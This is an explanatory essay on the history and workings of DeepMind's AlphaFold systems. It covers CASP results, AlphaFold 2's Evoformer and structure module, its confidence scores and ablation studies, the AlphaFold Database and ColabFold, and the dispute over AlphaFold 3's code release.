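DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, first entered CASP in 2018. Its system, now known as AlphaFold 1, also started from an alignment of homologs. Most groups predicted whether two amino acids were in contact, usually defined as within 8 ångströms, but AlphaFold 1 predicted the distance between them and how certain that prediction was. For every pair, a neural network similar to those used to recognise images assigned a probability to each of 64 distance intervals between 2 and 22 ångströms. Senior and colleagues trained the network on 29,427 protein domains from the PDB.

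They then turned the probabilities into a quantity that a computer could minimise:

V = −Σ [ log P(dᵢⱼ | sequence, alignment) − log P(dᵢⱼ | length) ]

The sum runs over all pairs, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between amino acids i and j in a trial structure. The second term corrects for distances that are common in any protein of that length. Suppose the network assigns one pair a 50% probability of being 6 ångströms apart and a 1% probability of being 15 ångströms apart. Without the correction, the pair adds 0.7 to V at 6 ångströms and 4.6 at 15 ångströms, so V falls as the two amino acids move to the more likely distance.

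The trial structure is a chain with two adjustable angles for each amino acid. The program uses gradient descent: it calculates how V would change with each angle, turns all the angles slightly in the direction that lowers V, and repeats this for several hundred steps. V also includes smaller terms for likely backbone angles and for atoms that collide, but the distances contributed most to the accuracy. The system's average TM score, which measures how well the overall shape matches on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.64 on the team's own test proteins, and 0.27 without the distances.

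DeepMind's team began the 2018 round with fragment assembly but switched to gradient descent partway through, after finding that this simpler method worked at least as well. AlphaFold 1 came first among 98 groups on the harder targets. It reached a TM score of 0.7 or more on 24 of 43 hard domains, while the next best group did so on 14. The result looks more modest by GDT_TS, for which *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* reports an average of 61.4 and scores of 70 or higher on only 11 of the 43 domains.

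The best scores on hard targets therefore rose from about 40 to about 60 in two years. Easier targets do not seem to explain the rise, since the assessors Abriata and Dal Peraro judged the 2016 and 2018 sets roughly similar in difficulty. DeepMind was not responsible for all of the progress. In *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019) credit their academic group's third place to deep learning and predicted distances, which AlphaFold 1 also used. Across all targets, AlphaFold 1 had the single best model in only about a third of cases.

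### Why a company overtook the universities

Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a research fellow at Harvard who had entered a program of his own, described the mood at the 2018 meeting in a widely read essay, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He wrote that academic researchers felt "existential angst", because people who had spent their careers trying to make crystallographers obsolete now worried about becoming obsolete themselves. Many had first feared that DeepMind had found a brilliant new principle. They were relieved to learn that its ideas were familiar, and then attributed its success to Alphabet's money.

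AlQuraishi estimated that the second-placed group, led by Yang Zhang, had improved by about as much as the field usually did in one round, and that AlphaFold 1 was ahead of Zhang's group by about the same amount. He thought academics could have achieved this themselves. Jinbo Xu's group had also predicted distances, but it kept only the most likely distance for each pair of residues and used a simple program to fold the chain. Zhang's group had a sophisticated folding program but used only predicted contacts. Together the two groups might have rivalled AlphaFold 1, but they were competitors and worked largely in secret.

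AlQuraishi blamed CASP for part of this. Groups guarded their ideas until the results came out, so the field in effect shared what it had learned once every two years, while DeepMind's team of about ten could presumably do so all the time. Universities also employed almost no professional software engineers. He criticized drug companies more harshly, because they had spent almost nothing on structure prediction even though they had far more to gain from it than Alphabet did. Some of them also held private collections of structures that rivalled the PDB for certain protein families.

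The complaint about secrecy is fairly convincing, because Xu and Zhang together had most of the pieces. The engineers' contribution is harder to judge. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold 1's improvement came from simple ideas and half from engineering, but nobody ran an experiment to separate the two. He also expected that, if the trend held, programs would need two more rounds to get the overall fold right for most proteins. AlphaFold 2 did so in the next round, in 2020, with a median score of 92.4.

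Cavalli (2024), in *Responding to Advances in AI*, studied academic groups that took part in CASP and found that their response to AlphaFold 1 depended on who ran them. Heads with broad expertise shrank their laboratories and hired for a wider mix of skills, while specialists expanded theirs and hired more computer scientists. Hill and Stein summarise the finding as applying to specialists in the life sciences. Some of this hiring might have happened anyway, since deep learning was spreading through the field before DeepMind arrived. But the split suggests that AlphaFold 1 drove some laboratories to compete harder and others to scale back.

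### CASP as a research tool

DeepMind had no track record in structural biology, and researchers would have been rightly suspicious if it had announced that it had beaten the field on proteins of its own choosing. CASP let it show in a single season that it had done so. Despite his criticism, AlQuraishi thought the results would have been much less convincing anywhere else.

Researchers also learned from CASP which ideas deserved more work. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* credits CASP with demonstrating the value of fragment assembly, searches for remote homologs and, later, contacts inferred from evolution. Other researchers copied the format to test predictions of how proteins bind to each other (CAPRI) and to test prediction servers automatically (CAMEO).

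CASP targets remained useful after their structures were released. Senior and colleagues used 27 hard domains from the 2014 round to decide when to stop training their network, and 27 from 2016 to choose between versions of it. DeepMind therefore used CASP to develop AlphaFold 1 as well as to test it. CASP itself depended on experimental laboratories that were willing to share unreleased structures. It met the standard for infrastructure set out earlier long before AlphaFold existed.

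A program with a good average score can still predict a particular protein badly, so since 2006 CASP has also tested how well programs estimate the accuracy of individual models. AlphaFold 1 gave a similar indication of accuracy for the distances it predicted between pairs of residues. When its network spread the probability for a pair over a wide range of distances, its best guess tended to be less accurate.

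AlQuraishi proposed speeding up the two-year cycle by having groups publish more often between rounds, using standard sets of training and test proteins such as ProteinNet, which he had built. The answers in such sets are public, so this brings back some of the risk that led Moult to start CASP. AlQuraishi thought the risk was worth taking because most researchers had by then learned to keep their training and test proteins apart.

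## 2020: AlphaFold 2 and what it learned from

DeepMind returned to CASP in the summer of 2020 with AlphaFold 2, a completely different system from AlphaFold 1. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT_TS of 87 on the hardest targets. AlphaFold 1 had reached 58.9 on such targets two years earlier.

David Baker's laboratory came second in CASP's ranking. In the table below, the errors come from *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the average TM scores from *Protein Structure Prediction*, and the ranking totals from *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

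| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Average TM score, all 87 targets | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Average TM score, 23 hardest targets | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Total in CASP's ranking | 244.0 | 92.1 |

A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so the typical backbone error was smaller than an atom. This measure leaves out the worst-placed 5% of amino acids in each protein, which lowers every group's reported error. With all amino acids included, half of AlphaFold 2's models had a backbone error below 1.6 ångströms.

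The assessors knew the system only as group 427. One of them, Nick Grishin, remarked at an online meeting that August that the group was either close to solving the folding problem or had "cheated somehow". Andrei Lupas's laboratory, which was also assessing the models, could test for cheating with a membrane receptor from a single-celled microbe. It had held diffraction data from the receptor for almost ten years but had never managed to recover the phases. The laboratory entered the receptor as a target, knowing that no group could have copied the unsolved structure. AlphaFold 2's model scored around 80, and the next best scored around 55. Lupas and colleagues then readily solved the structure by molecular replacement with the AlphaFold 2 model. The other groups' models had the right overall fold but too many local errors to make good starting points.

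### From one sequence to two tables

When a biologist enters a protein of 300 amino acids, AlphaFold 2 first searches for homologs, as AlphaFold 1 did. Standard programs search databases of billions of sequences and line up the relatives they find under the new sequence. Another search looks for a few homologs with solved structures, called templates. Jumper and colleagues tuned these searches to miss as few relatives as possible, at the risk of including some false matches. The network's training data included the same kind of false matches.

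Earlier systems, including AlphaFold 1, reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of positions before feeding it to a network. AlphaFold 2 takes in the aligned sequences themselves and keeps two tables, which it revises throughout the calculation. The sequence table has a row for each aligned protein and a column for each of the 300 positions. The pair table has a cell for each of the 90,000 pairs of positions, and each cell holds 128 numbers that describe how the two amino acids relate. The network learned how to use these numbers during training, without the designers assigning them meanings.

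Apart from what a template supplies, the pair table starts with only the identities of the two amino acids and their separation along the chain, as Hayduk (2026) explains in *The Annotated AlphaFold2*, a walk-through with working code. The table treats all separations beyond 32 places alike. Evidence from evolution reaches it only in the next stage.

### The exchange between the tables

The Evoformer, the largest part of the system, is a stack of 48 blocks that share a design but have their own learned parameters. Each block first updates the sequence table using attention, a method from machine translation. The network computes a query, a key and a value from every cell, each a list of numbers. It compares each cell's query with the keys of other cells, then updates the cell with an average of their values, weighted toward the best matches. One round of attention compares positions in the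 same protein along each row, with weights adjusted by the pair table. Another compares the same position across species down each column.

The block then uses the sequence table to update the pair table:

zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ + W · (1/S) Σₛ (mₛᵢ ⊗ mₛⱼ)

Here zᵢⱼ is the cell for positions i and j in the pair table, mₛᵢ is the cell for sequence s and position i in the sequence table, and S is the number of sequences. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, and W is a set of learned weights.

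The earlier invented alignment of paired mutations shows why this helps. Positions 2 and 7 always had opposite charges, so if lysine counts as +1 and glutamate as −1, their product is −1 in all four species and averages −1. Positions 3 and 6 varied independently. If their alternatives also count as +1 and −1, the product is +1 in two species and −1 in the other two, so it averages 0. The real network learns its own numbers for each amino acid and repeats the exchange in every block. Later blocks can therefore use structural information from earlier ones, for instance to give less weight to positions that vary together without touching.

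The remaining steps in the block deal with geometry. If amino acid i is 5 ångströms from k, and k is 6 ångströms from j, then i and j can be at most 11 ångströms apart. AlphaFold 1 predicted each distance without any guarantee of this kind, and its folding step had to find a compromise between distances that contradicted one another. AlphaFold 2 updates each cell of the pair table using the two cells that complete a triangle with it. Without its scaling steps, one version of the update is:

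zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ + Σₖ aᵢₖ · bⱼₖ

The network computes a and b from the pair table's cells for (i, k) and (j, k), and the sum runs over all possible choices of the third amino acid, k. A second kind of triangle update uses attention to do a similar job. Jumper and colleagues found that either kind alone was enough for high accuracy, but using both was more accurate.

The two updates make it easy for the network to learn consistent distances but do not force it to. Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) were the first to test directly whether it does, in *Match and Correct*. They used OpenFold, an independent copy of AlphaFold 2, and trained simple statistical models to estimate distances from the pair table after each of the 48 blocks, for 552 proteins. Impossible triangles peaked around blocks 6 to 10, fell until about block 20, rose to a second peak just after block 30 and then fell again. When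 the team skipped the triangle updates in the early blocks and then in a longer stretch of blocks, accuracy dropped suddenly once the stretch reached about block 30, which fits the last decline. But randomly rearranged errors produced similar rises and falls, so the pattern may partly reflect how easy the distances are to estimate at each stage.

### Placing the amino acids

The structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It takes the pair table and the first row of the sequence table, which represents the biologist's protein. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid triangle with a position and an orientation. All 300 triangles start at the same point, facing the same way. The module then moves and turns them over several rounds, without enforcing the bonds that should join them into a chain. This lets it correct all parts of the protein at once, whereas in a connected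 chain a small turn in the middle would swing everything beyond it.

In each round, the module uses invariant point attention, a form of attention that accounts for positions in space. For every amino acid, it computes a few points relative to that amino acid's triangle and places them in the shared space. Amino acids whose points lie close together influence each other more. Rotating the whole protein changes none of these distances, so the module does not have to relearn the same structure in every orientation. Small networks then predict the angles of the side chains. Finally, a conventional physics program can repair strained bonds, though this does not make the predicted structure more accurate.

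The system then feeds its results back in and runs the whole network again, three more times by default, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. To see how the predicted structure develops, they trained a separate structure module for each Evoformer block, which gave 192 intermediate structures over the four passes. For LmrP, a bacterial protein in the 2020 CASP, the structure was right within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the pieces through nearly its full depth before the structure settled.

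Not counting the database search, one prediction for a protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on a single graphics processor.

### Training on the PDB and on its own predictions

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on structures that the PDB had released by 30 April 2018, two years before the CASP round began. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of distinct structures at about 132,000. The team grouped similar sequences and sampled each member of a large group less often, so that much-studied proteins such as HIV-1 protease would not dominate the training. They trained the model on stretches of 256 amino acids, later 384, rather than on whole proteins. The main training took about a week on 128 processor cores, and a final stage took four more days.

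Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce an error, and the choice of error matters. AlphaFold 1's network learned only to predict distances. AlphaFold 2 learns from the error in the final coordinates, so every part of the system adjusts to improve the structure itself. The main error is the frame-aligned point error:

FAPE = average over k and i of min(|Tₖ⁻¹xᵢ − T̂ₖ⁻¹x̂ᵢ|, c)

Here xᵢ is the predicted position of atom i and x̂ᵢ is its position in the experimental structure. Tₖ⁻¹ and T̂ₖ⁻¹ convert those positions into coordinates relative to amino acid k in the predicted and experimental structures, respectively. In effect, the calculation aligns the two structures so that amino acid k matches exactly, measures how far off every atom is, and repeats this for every k. The cap c keeps one badly misplaced region from dominating the error. The error also penalises mirror images, which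 a comparison of distances alone would miss because a structure and its mirror image have the same internal distances.

At the same time, the network was also trained to predict distances from the pair table, estimate its own accuracy, and fill in amino acids that the team had hidden or changed in the alignment. To restore a hidden amino acid, the network has to use the rest of the alignment, so this task teaches it how positions vary together without anyone choosing a statistic in advance.

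The team then enlarged the training set with the system's own output. A first version of the network predicted structures for 355,993 sequences, most of which had no experimental structure, and the team kept the confident predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. The new network could have learned the old one's mistakes, but the team gave it thinned-out alignments and fragments of the proteins, so it had to reach the same answers from less evidence. Jumper and colleagues report that the procedure improved accuracy considerably. Most of the examples in AlphaFold 2's final training were therefore purely computed models, which the PDB had excluded since 2006, but they still derived from the archive because the first network had learned from its experimental structures.

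### How a biologist reads the confidence scores

AlphaFold 2 gives every amino acid a pLDDT, a number from 0 to 100 that predicts how well the modelled structure around it would match an experimental one. pLDDT is an estimate of a measure called lDDT, which compares the amino acid's distances to all others within 15 ångströms in the experimental structure with the same distances in the model. lDDT is the average of the percentages of distances that are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. For example, if an amino acid has 20 such neighbours, and the model reproduces 10 of the distances to within 0.5 ångströms, 14 to within 1, 18 to within 2 and all 20 to within 4, its score is (50 + 70 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 77.5.

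A biologist can usually trust the backbone where pLDDT is above 70. Above 90, most side chains should also be right, and their first angle is correct about 80% of the time. Side-chain accuracy matters to someone studying where a drug binds. Scores below 50 often mark stretches that have no fixed shape, at least on their own. The model may draw such a stretch as a long, loose ribbon whose path is meaningless.

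Jumper and colleagues checked pLDDT against 10,795 protein chains released after the training cut-off. On average, the predicted score was very close to the true one, but the correlation was 0.76, so a single prediction could be noticeably better or worse than its score suggested. The check also covered only proteins whose structures laboratories had solved.

Since pLDDT assesses positions only relative to nearby amino acids, it can be high throughout a protein whose parts are in the wrong places relative to each other. The second score, predicted aligned error, helps detect such errors. For each pair of amino acids, it estimates how many ångströms out of place the second would be if the predicted and true structures were lined up on the first. AlphaFold 2 presents the results as a square chart with one row and one column per amino acid.

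A protein might have one domain at positions 1 to 140 and another at 160 to 300, both with a pLDDT above 90. If the predicted aligned error is about 3 ångströms within each domain but 25 between them, a biologist can use either domain but should ignore the angle at which they meet. If the error is about 3 ångströms between the domains too, their contact surface is probably also right. DeepMind (2021) published two real examples. Both proteins had confidently predicted domains, but only one had confident relative domain positions.

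These scores affect whether a prediction can count as a finding, because they give biologists reason to trust some parts of a model and discard others. But the scores are the system's own estimates of its accuracy, and laboratories later found that some confident predictions were wrong.

### Which parts mattered

Jumper and colleagues trained versions of AlphaFold 2 with one or more parts missing and tested them on the CASP targets and on 2,261 newer protein chains. They concluded that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. AlQuraishi, who had reviewed the paper for publication, found some of the results startling and discussed them in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021).

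Removing invariant point attention, which many researchers had expected to be the key to the system, made almost no difference as long as recycling stayed in place. Accuracy fell considerably only when both were removed. Each seems able to do much of the refining of a rough structure without the other. The importance of recycling by itself is less clear. AlQuraishi thought the system did nearly as well without it, but a reader of his essay objected that the same results showed a large drop, and Jumper and colleagues say that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy". The exercise with hidden letters mattered most for proteins with few known relatives. It gave no benefit when the alignment contained only one sequence, since there were no relatives to compare.

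Another way to test a part is to switch it off in a trained network. Hayes and Krishnan, in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, found that several components were critical for most proteins, while the importance of others varied between proteins, in several cases with the protein's length. Khire and colleagues found that the plain processing layer at the end of each block was essential. As they skipped it in more of the early blocks, the TM score fell by around 0.7 between blocks 10 and 20. Such tests can exaggerate a part's importance, because a network trained without it might have learned to compensate.

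Gut and Lemmin (2024), in *Dissecting AlphaFold2's capabilities with limited sequence information*, tested the system without related sequences. They gave it the protein's own sequence, a correct backbone and an estimated position for the first atom of each side chain. AlphaFold 2 then placed the side chains about as well as FASPR, a program written for that task. It could also largely restore structures that had been flattened into a plane, but not those squashed onto a line. Gut and Lemmin conclude that the network has learned something like an energy function, a measure of how physically plausible a structure is, which works best over short distances. This is compatible with its poor results on folding pathways, because a program can recognise a plausible finished structure without modelling how the chain folds into it.

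The paper also changed AlQuraishi's view of DeepMind's advantage, which he had expected to come partly from sheer computing power. Instead he found careful engineering that made brute force unnecessary, and enough new ideas for six or seven ordinary papers. He now estimated that universities would have needed at least five or six years to get as far, though a friend of his had suggested two. This is one expert's guess, but it supports the case that DeepMind's team made a contribution that would otherwise have come much later.

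### Structures, sequences and templates

AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures from examples in the PDB. To find out how many examples it needed, Ahdritz and colleagues retrained OpenFold on random samples of the archive. With 10,000 protein chains, less than 8% of the full set, the average lDDT passed 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a peak of 0.83 for the full set. With 1,000 chains it reached 0.64, slightly above AlphaFold 1's median of 0.62 in the 2018 CASP, though on different proteins. These were short training runs, and the networks had not yet learned rarer features such as uncommon kinds of helix.

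The variety of the training structures mattered more than their number. A network trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the known fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. This supports the case for solving structures from unfamiliar families. A small archive would therefore have been enough only if it had been as varied as the PDB, and nobody in the 1990s could have picked the right 10,000 proteins in advance.

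After training, the network can run without the PDB, but it needs sequence databases for every new prediction. One of those DeepMind used, the Big Fantastic Database, groups 2.2 billion sequences into 66 million families. Many of the sequences come from DNA that researchers collected in soil and seawater without knowing which organisms it belonged to. When Jumper and colleagues repeated the CASP predictions without this database, the average GDT score fell by 0.4 points. Without MGnify, another collection of environmental sequences, it fell by 0.7. Without either, it fell by 6.1, because each database had largely made up for the absence of the other. Scores for most targets barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

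AlphaFold 2 can mostly do without templates. Three of its five standard networks do not use them, and Gut and Lemmin note that the other two make little use of them when the alignment is deep. *Improving protein structure prediction using templates and sequence embedding* gave the system better templates than its own search had found, and the average TM score on the harder CASP targets rose by less than 0.01. *Protein structure and folding pathway prediction based on remote homologs recognition* argues that template quality matters, since AlphaFold 2 reached a TM score of 0.9 or more for 88% of the proteins with a good template. But a protein with a good template also resembles structures the network was trained on, so this correlation does not show that the template itself helped.

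### Where accuracy falls

AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply when a typical position in the alignment is covered by fewer than about 30 related sequences, after discounting near-duplicates. Beyond about 100, more sequences add little. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the rough fold, but can then refine it without relying much on the alignment. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* found almost no link between accuracy and the number of related sequences among the 2020 CASP targets. But CASP had only about a hundred targets, and Jumper and colleagues saw the threshold in a sample of thousands.

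AlphaFold 2 probably predicts proteins from viruses that infect bacteria less accurately, because these proteins evolve quickly and the databases contain few of their relatives. *Keeping it in the family* reports that using confident models of other proteins in the same family as templates raised the confidence of some poor predictions. For some proteins this worked only when the researchers left out the alignment, perhaps because a bad alignment had obscured the information in the template.

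AlphaFold 2 also does worse on proteins that get their shape from binding to a different protein, since it predicts one chain at a time. Of the five CASP targets on which it scored below 70, three were parts of larger complexes, and the other two had reference structures determined by NMR. Bouatta and colleagues suggest that those NMR structures may have been less accurate, or that AlphaFold 2 may have learned to predict the shape a protein takes in a crystal, because most structures in the PDB are crystal structures.

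The system has no input for temperature, acidity or bound molecules, and learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the archive. This sometimes helps the user. In one CASP target, it arranged the side chains correctly around a zinc ion that it could not represent. But a protein that changes shape when it binds something has more than one correct structure, and the user cannot specify which one to predict.

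### What later systems kept

AlphaFold 2's design is now more than five years old, and its successors have replaced much of it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the new system still builds up a pair table over 48 blocks, processes pairs in largely the same way, and still gives pLDDT and predicted aligned error. But AlphaFold 3 processes the alignment in only four small blocks and then discards it.

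AlphaFold 3 drops AlphaFold 2's structure module, with its rigid triangles and invariant point attention. The team had found that removing most of the module's complexity did little harm, and the triangles were awkward for molecules that are not proteins. AlphaFold 3 instead uses diffusion, a method also common in image generators, which starts from randomly scattered atoms and removes the randomness step by step. Diffusion tended to produce tidy structure in stretches that have none. The team reduced this problem by adding predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2 to the training data, so that AlphaFold 3 learned to draw such stretches as loose ribbons. Like AlphaFold 2, it is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

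## 2021 to 2026: free release, restricted release and independent copies

The 2020 CASP round showed biologists how good AlphaFold 2 was, but they could not yet use it. They had some reason to worry about what DeepMind would release, because the code it had published for AlphaFold 1 worked only on proteins from the 2018 round. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method and code on 15 July 2021, about eight months after the 2020 round. *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era* (2023), an online guide for biologists, calls that wait an eternity.

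David Baker's laboratory released a rival program, RoseTTAFold, at the same time. AlphaFold 2's performance at CASP had inspired it, and it was nearly as accurate. *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* describes RoseTTAFold as a network with three tracks, for the sequence, the distances between amino acids and the three-dimensional coordinates, which exchange information throughout the calculation. RoseTTAFold and other academic programs were available on public servers, and *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era* suggests that this may have pushed DeepMind to release everything. That is plausible, but DeepMind must have submitted its paper to *Nature* well before July, so the competition may have influenced the terms of the release more than the decision to publish.

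The release included AlphaFold 2's code and its weights, the numbers that the network had learned in training, so other groups could run and change it without repeating the training. More than half of the methods in CASP's 2022 round used AlphaFold 2 in some form, and several groups improved on the standard version. Some gave it better alignments or templates. Others used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network so that each run predicts a slightly different structure, and generated thousands of structures per protein in the hope that some would be better.

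### The database and its gaps

Many biologists only wanted to see the structure of one protein, and the AlphaFold Database let them look up a prediction. DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute near Cambridge, England, opened it in July 2021. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, the paper that introduced it, reports more than 360,000 predicted structures from 21 model organisms, species that laboratories study intensively. That was already twice the number of experimental structures in the PDB. A year later the database held more than 200 million predictions, covering most of UniProt, the standard catalogue of protein sequences. Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*, put the total at over 214 million.

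Users of EMBL-EBI's AlphaFold Protein Structure Database can search by a protein's name or sequence, view the model with its confidence scores and download it. Companies can use the data on the same terms as universities, which require only that users credit the source.

The database left out very long proteins, probably because AlphaFold 2's table of amino-acid pairs grows with the square of a protein's length. The table for a protein of 3,000 amino acids has a hundred times as many entries as the table for a protein of 300.

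The AlphaFold database also left out viruses. *Studying the Deep Evolution of Viruses in the Era of AI Structure* describes this as a serious gap because the PDB was a poor substitute. About a quarter of the PDB's roughly 34,000 viral structures came from two viruses, HIV-1 and the one that causes COVID-19. Virologists and programmers made the missing predictions themselves. For *BFVD*, Kim, Levy Karin and colleagues (2024) grouped viral sequences by similarity and predicted a structure for one representative of each group, 351,242 in all. Within a year, such projects had produced about 4.4 million viral structures.

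EMBL-EBI has since added some of this work to the database, which by September 2026 held more than 260 million predictions. That month's additions included 5,279 confident models of two different viral proteins bound together, from a collaboration that had worked through 2,812 sets of viral proteins. Outside groups could fill the gap without DeepMind's help because they had AlphaFold 2's code and weights.

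### ColabFold

Biologists had to run AlphaFold 2 themselves if their protein was missing from the AlphaFold database, if they had made a mutant, or if they wanted to model two proteins together. Running it required a powerful graphics processor and several terabytes of sequence databases, and few biology laboratories had both.

Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues (2022), in *ColabFold*, removed most of this obstacle. ColabFold is a notebook, a web page containing code that the user can run, on Google's free cloud service. The user pastes in a sequence, and ColabFold sends it to a server that searches for homologs, so the user downloads no databases. The server uses MMseqs2, a much faster program than those DeepMind used. ColabFold then runs AlphaFold 2 with its original weights on the resulting alignment. *An accessible infrastructure for artificial intelligence using a Docker-based JupyterLab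 in Galaxy* reports that the search is 40 to 60 times faster, and large batches of predictions about 90 times faster.

Biochemistry teachers have used ColabFold in undergraduate classes. *Cracking AlphaFold2* reports that in its tests a prediction usually took between 30 minutes and an hour, and large proteins sometimes exhausted the memory and stopped the run. *Foldy* adds that sessions time out and that the free service is poorly suited to large batches. A laboratory that needs thousands of predictions can avoid most of these limits by running the same software on its own machines.

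ColabFold also spread new techniques. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 on single chains, but users discussed on Twitter how to make it predict complexes of several proteins, and ColabFold soon included the feature. DeepMind later released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version trained for complexes. *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era* calls ColabFold the real breakthrough. That seems unfair to the people who made AlphaFold 2 accurate, but a biologist without a computing cluster may well have agreed.

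### Two kinds of use

Romasanta, Wareham and Pujol Priego (2025), in *The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures*, asked whether scientists who use the database do different research from those who build on the method. They collected papers published up to August 2024 and found 13,049 that cited the 2021 AlphaFold 2 method paper but not the database paper. Another 659 cited only the database paper.

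They sorted the papers into ten topics with a program that finds words that tend to occur together in titles, abstracts and keywords. The database papers were more often about drug discovery, disease mechanisms and large molecular complexes, and the method papers were more often about structure prediction and machine learning. To compare the teams and their citations, they then paired each of the 659 database papers with a method paper from the same year and journal, or from the same year and field if the journal had no match.

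| | Database only | Method only | Likely to be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 7.7 | 8.0 | Yes |
| Organisations per paper | 4.9 | 5.6 | Probably not (p = 0.032) |
| Mean citations | 7.0 | 4.5 | Yes |

The median paper in both groups had one citation, so a few heavily cited papers account for the apparent gap in the means.

The difference in topics is believable, since some scientists look up a structure to answer a biological question and others try to improve prediction itself. Romasanta and colleagues also tentatively suggest that the database reduces the need for large collaborations that pool computers and expertise. This is less convincing, because ColabFold had already let researchers run the method without large computing resources, and the matching did not account for differences in funding or seniority.

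Citations are also a rough guide to use. By subtraction, 2,651 papers cited both works, four in five of all those that cited the database. The 659 that cited only the database are therefore an unusual minority, and a biologist who looked up a structure could easily have cited only the better-known method paper. Masaryk University in Brno, Czech Republic, produced the most database-only papers, 45, whereas the largest research institutions led the list for the method paper. Romasanta and colleagues take this as a hint that the database helps institutions with fewer resources, but a few productive groups in Brno could explain it.

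### AlphaFold 3 appears without its code

On 8 May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet set up in 2021. AlphaFold 3 could place ligands as well as proteins, which made it far more interesting than AlphaFold 2 to chemists designing drugs. Quanta Magazine reports that in the team's own tests on proteins with ligands, it was about 76% accurate, compared with 52% for the best alternative and 42% for the newest RoseTTAFold.

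This time the companies released neither code nor weights. They published pseudocode, which outlines the algorithm but cannot be run, and opened a free website, the AlphaFold Server. It accepted ten jobs a day, for non-commercial use only, and users had to choose ligands from a fixed list. Chemists could not enter newly designed molecules, so nobody outside the companies could test the model on the task that mattered most for drug design.

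Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight other scientists protested in an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They argued that other researchers had been able to test AlphaFold 2, adapt it and apply it to whole genomes only because they could download it. They wrote that turning AlphaFold 3's pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that nobody could then be sure it matched the original. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought a paper that disclosed so little belonged on a company website. More than 650 people had endorsed the letter by 16 May, and more than 1,000 by the end of the month.

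One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, he told the editors that publishing without the code would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised paper before it appeared.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein* (2024). She said that the journal's policy allowed exceptions, that editors considered issues such as biosecurity (the risk that someone could use a tool to make a biological weapon), and that pseudocode could support reproducibility. *Nature* added in an editorial that private companies fund most of the world's research but publish little of it in journals, and that journals should work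 with them so that more of their research is peer reviewed.

The editorial's point is reasonable, because a strict rule might have left biologists with a press release instead of a detailed paper. But Mohammed AlQuraishi, who was by then at Columbia University and rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from its pseudocode, objected that *Nature* expected academics to supply their code but excused a company. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, proposed that the companies could have released only a preprint, a paper that no journal has reviewed, until they were ready to release the rest.

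Commercial interests, which DeepMind itself cited, explain the restrictions much better than biosecurity does. John Jumper, who led AlphaFold 2's development, said the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. The published pseudocode also gave any capable group a way to build its own version. On the commercial side, the server's fixed list of ligands blocked the use that Isomorphic Labs was selling to drug companies.

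### The terms of the November release

Within days of the letter, after more than 500 people had signed it, the companies promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They did so on 11 November 2024, according to an update to Isomorphic Labs' original announcement. *Nature* had said it would update the paper after the release, and Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) published an *Addendum* on 27 November.

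DeepMind had at first limited AlphaFold 2's weights to non-commercial use too, and lifted that limit in January 2022. The conditions on AlphaFold 3's weights went further. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form lists them:

- Only people at universities, non-profit organisations, government bodies and similar institutions may apply, and Google approves each request at its sole discretion.
- They may not use the weights or the predictions for commercial work, including research on behalf of a company.
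- They may not use the predictions to train a similar structure-prediction model.
- They may share the weights only within their own organisation. Each downloaded file contains an identifier that links it to the request.

The condition on training stands out because the PDB, which supplied AlphaFold's own training data, makes no such demand.

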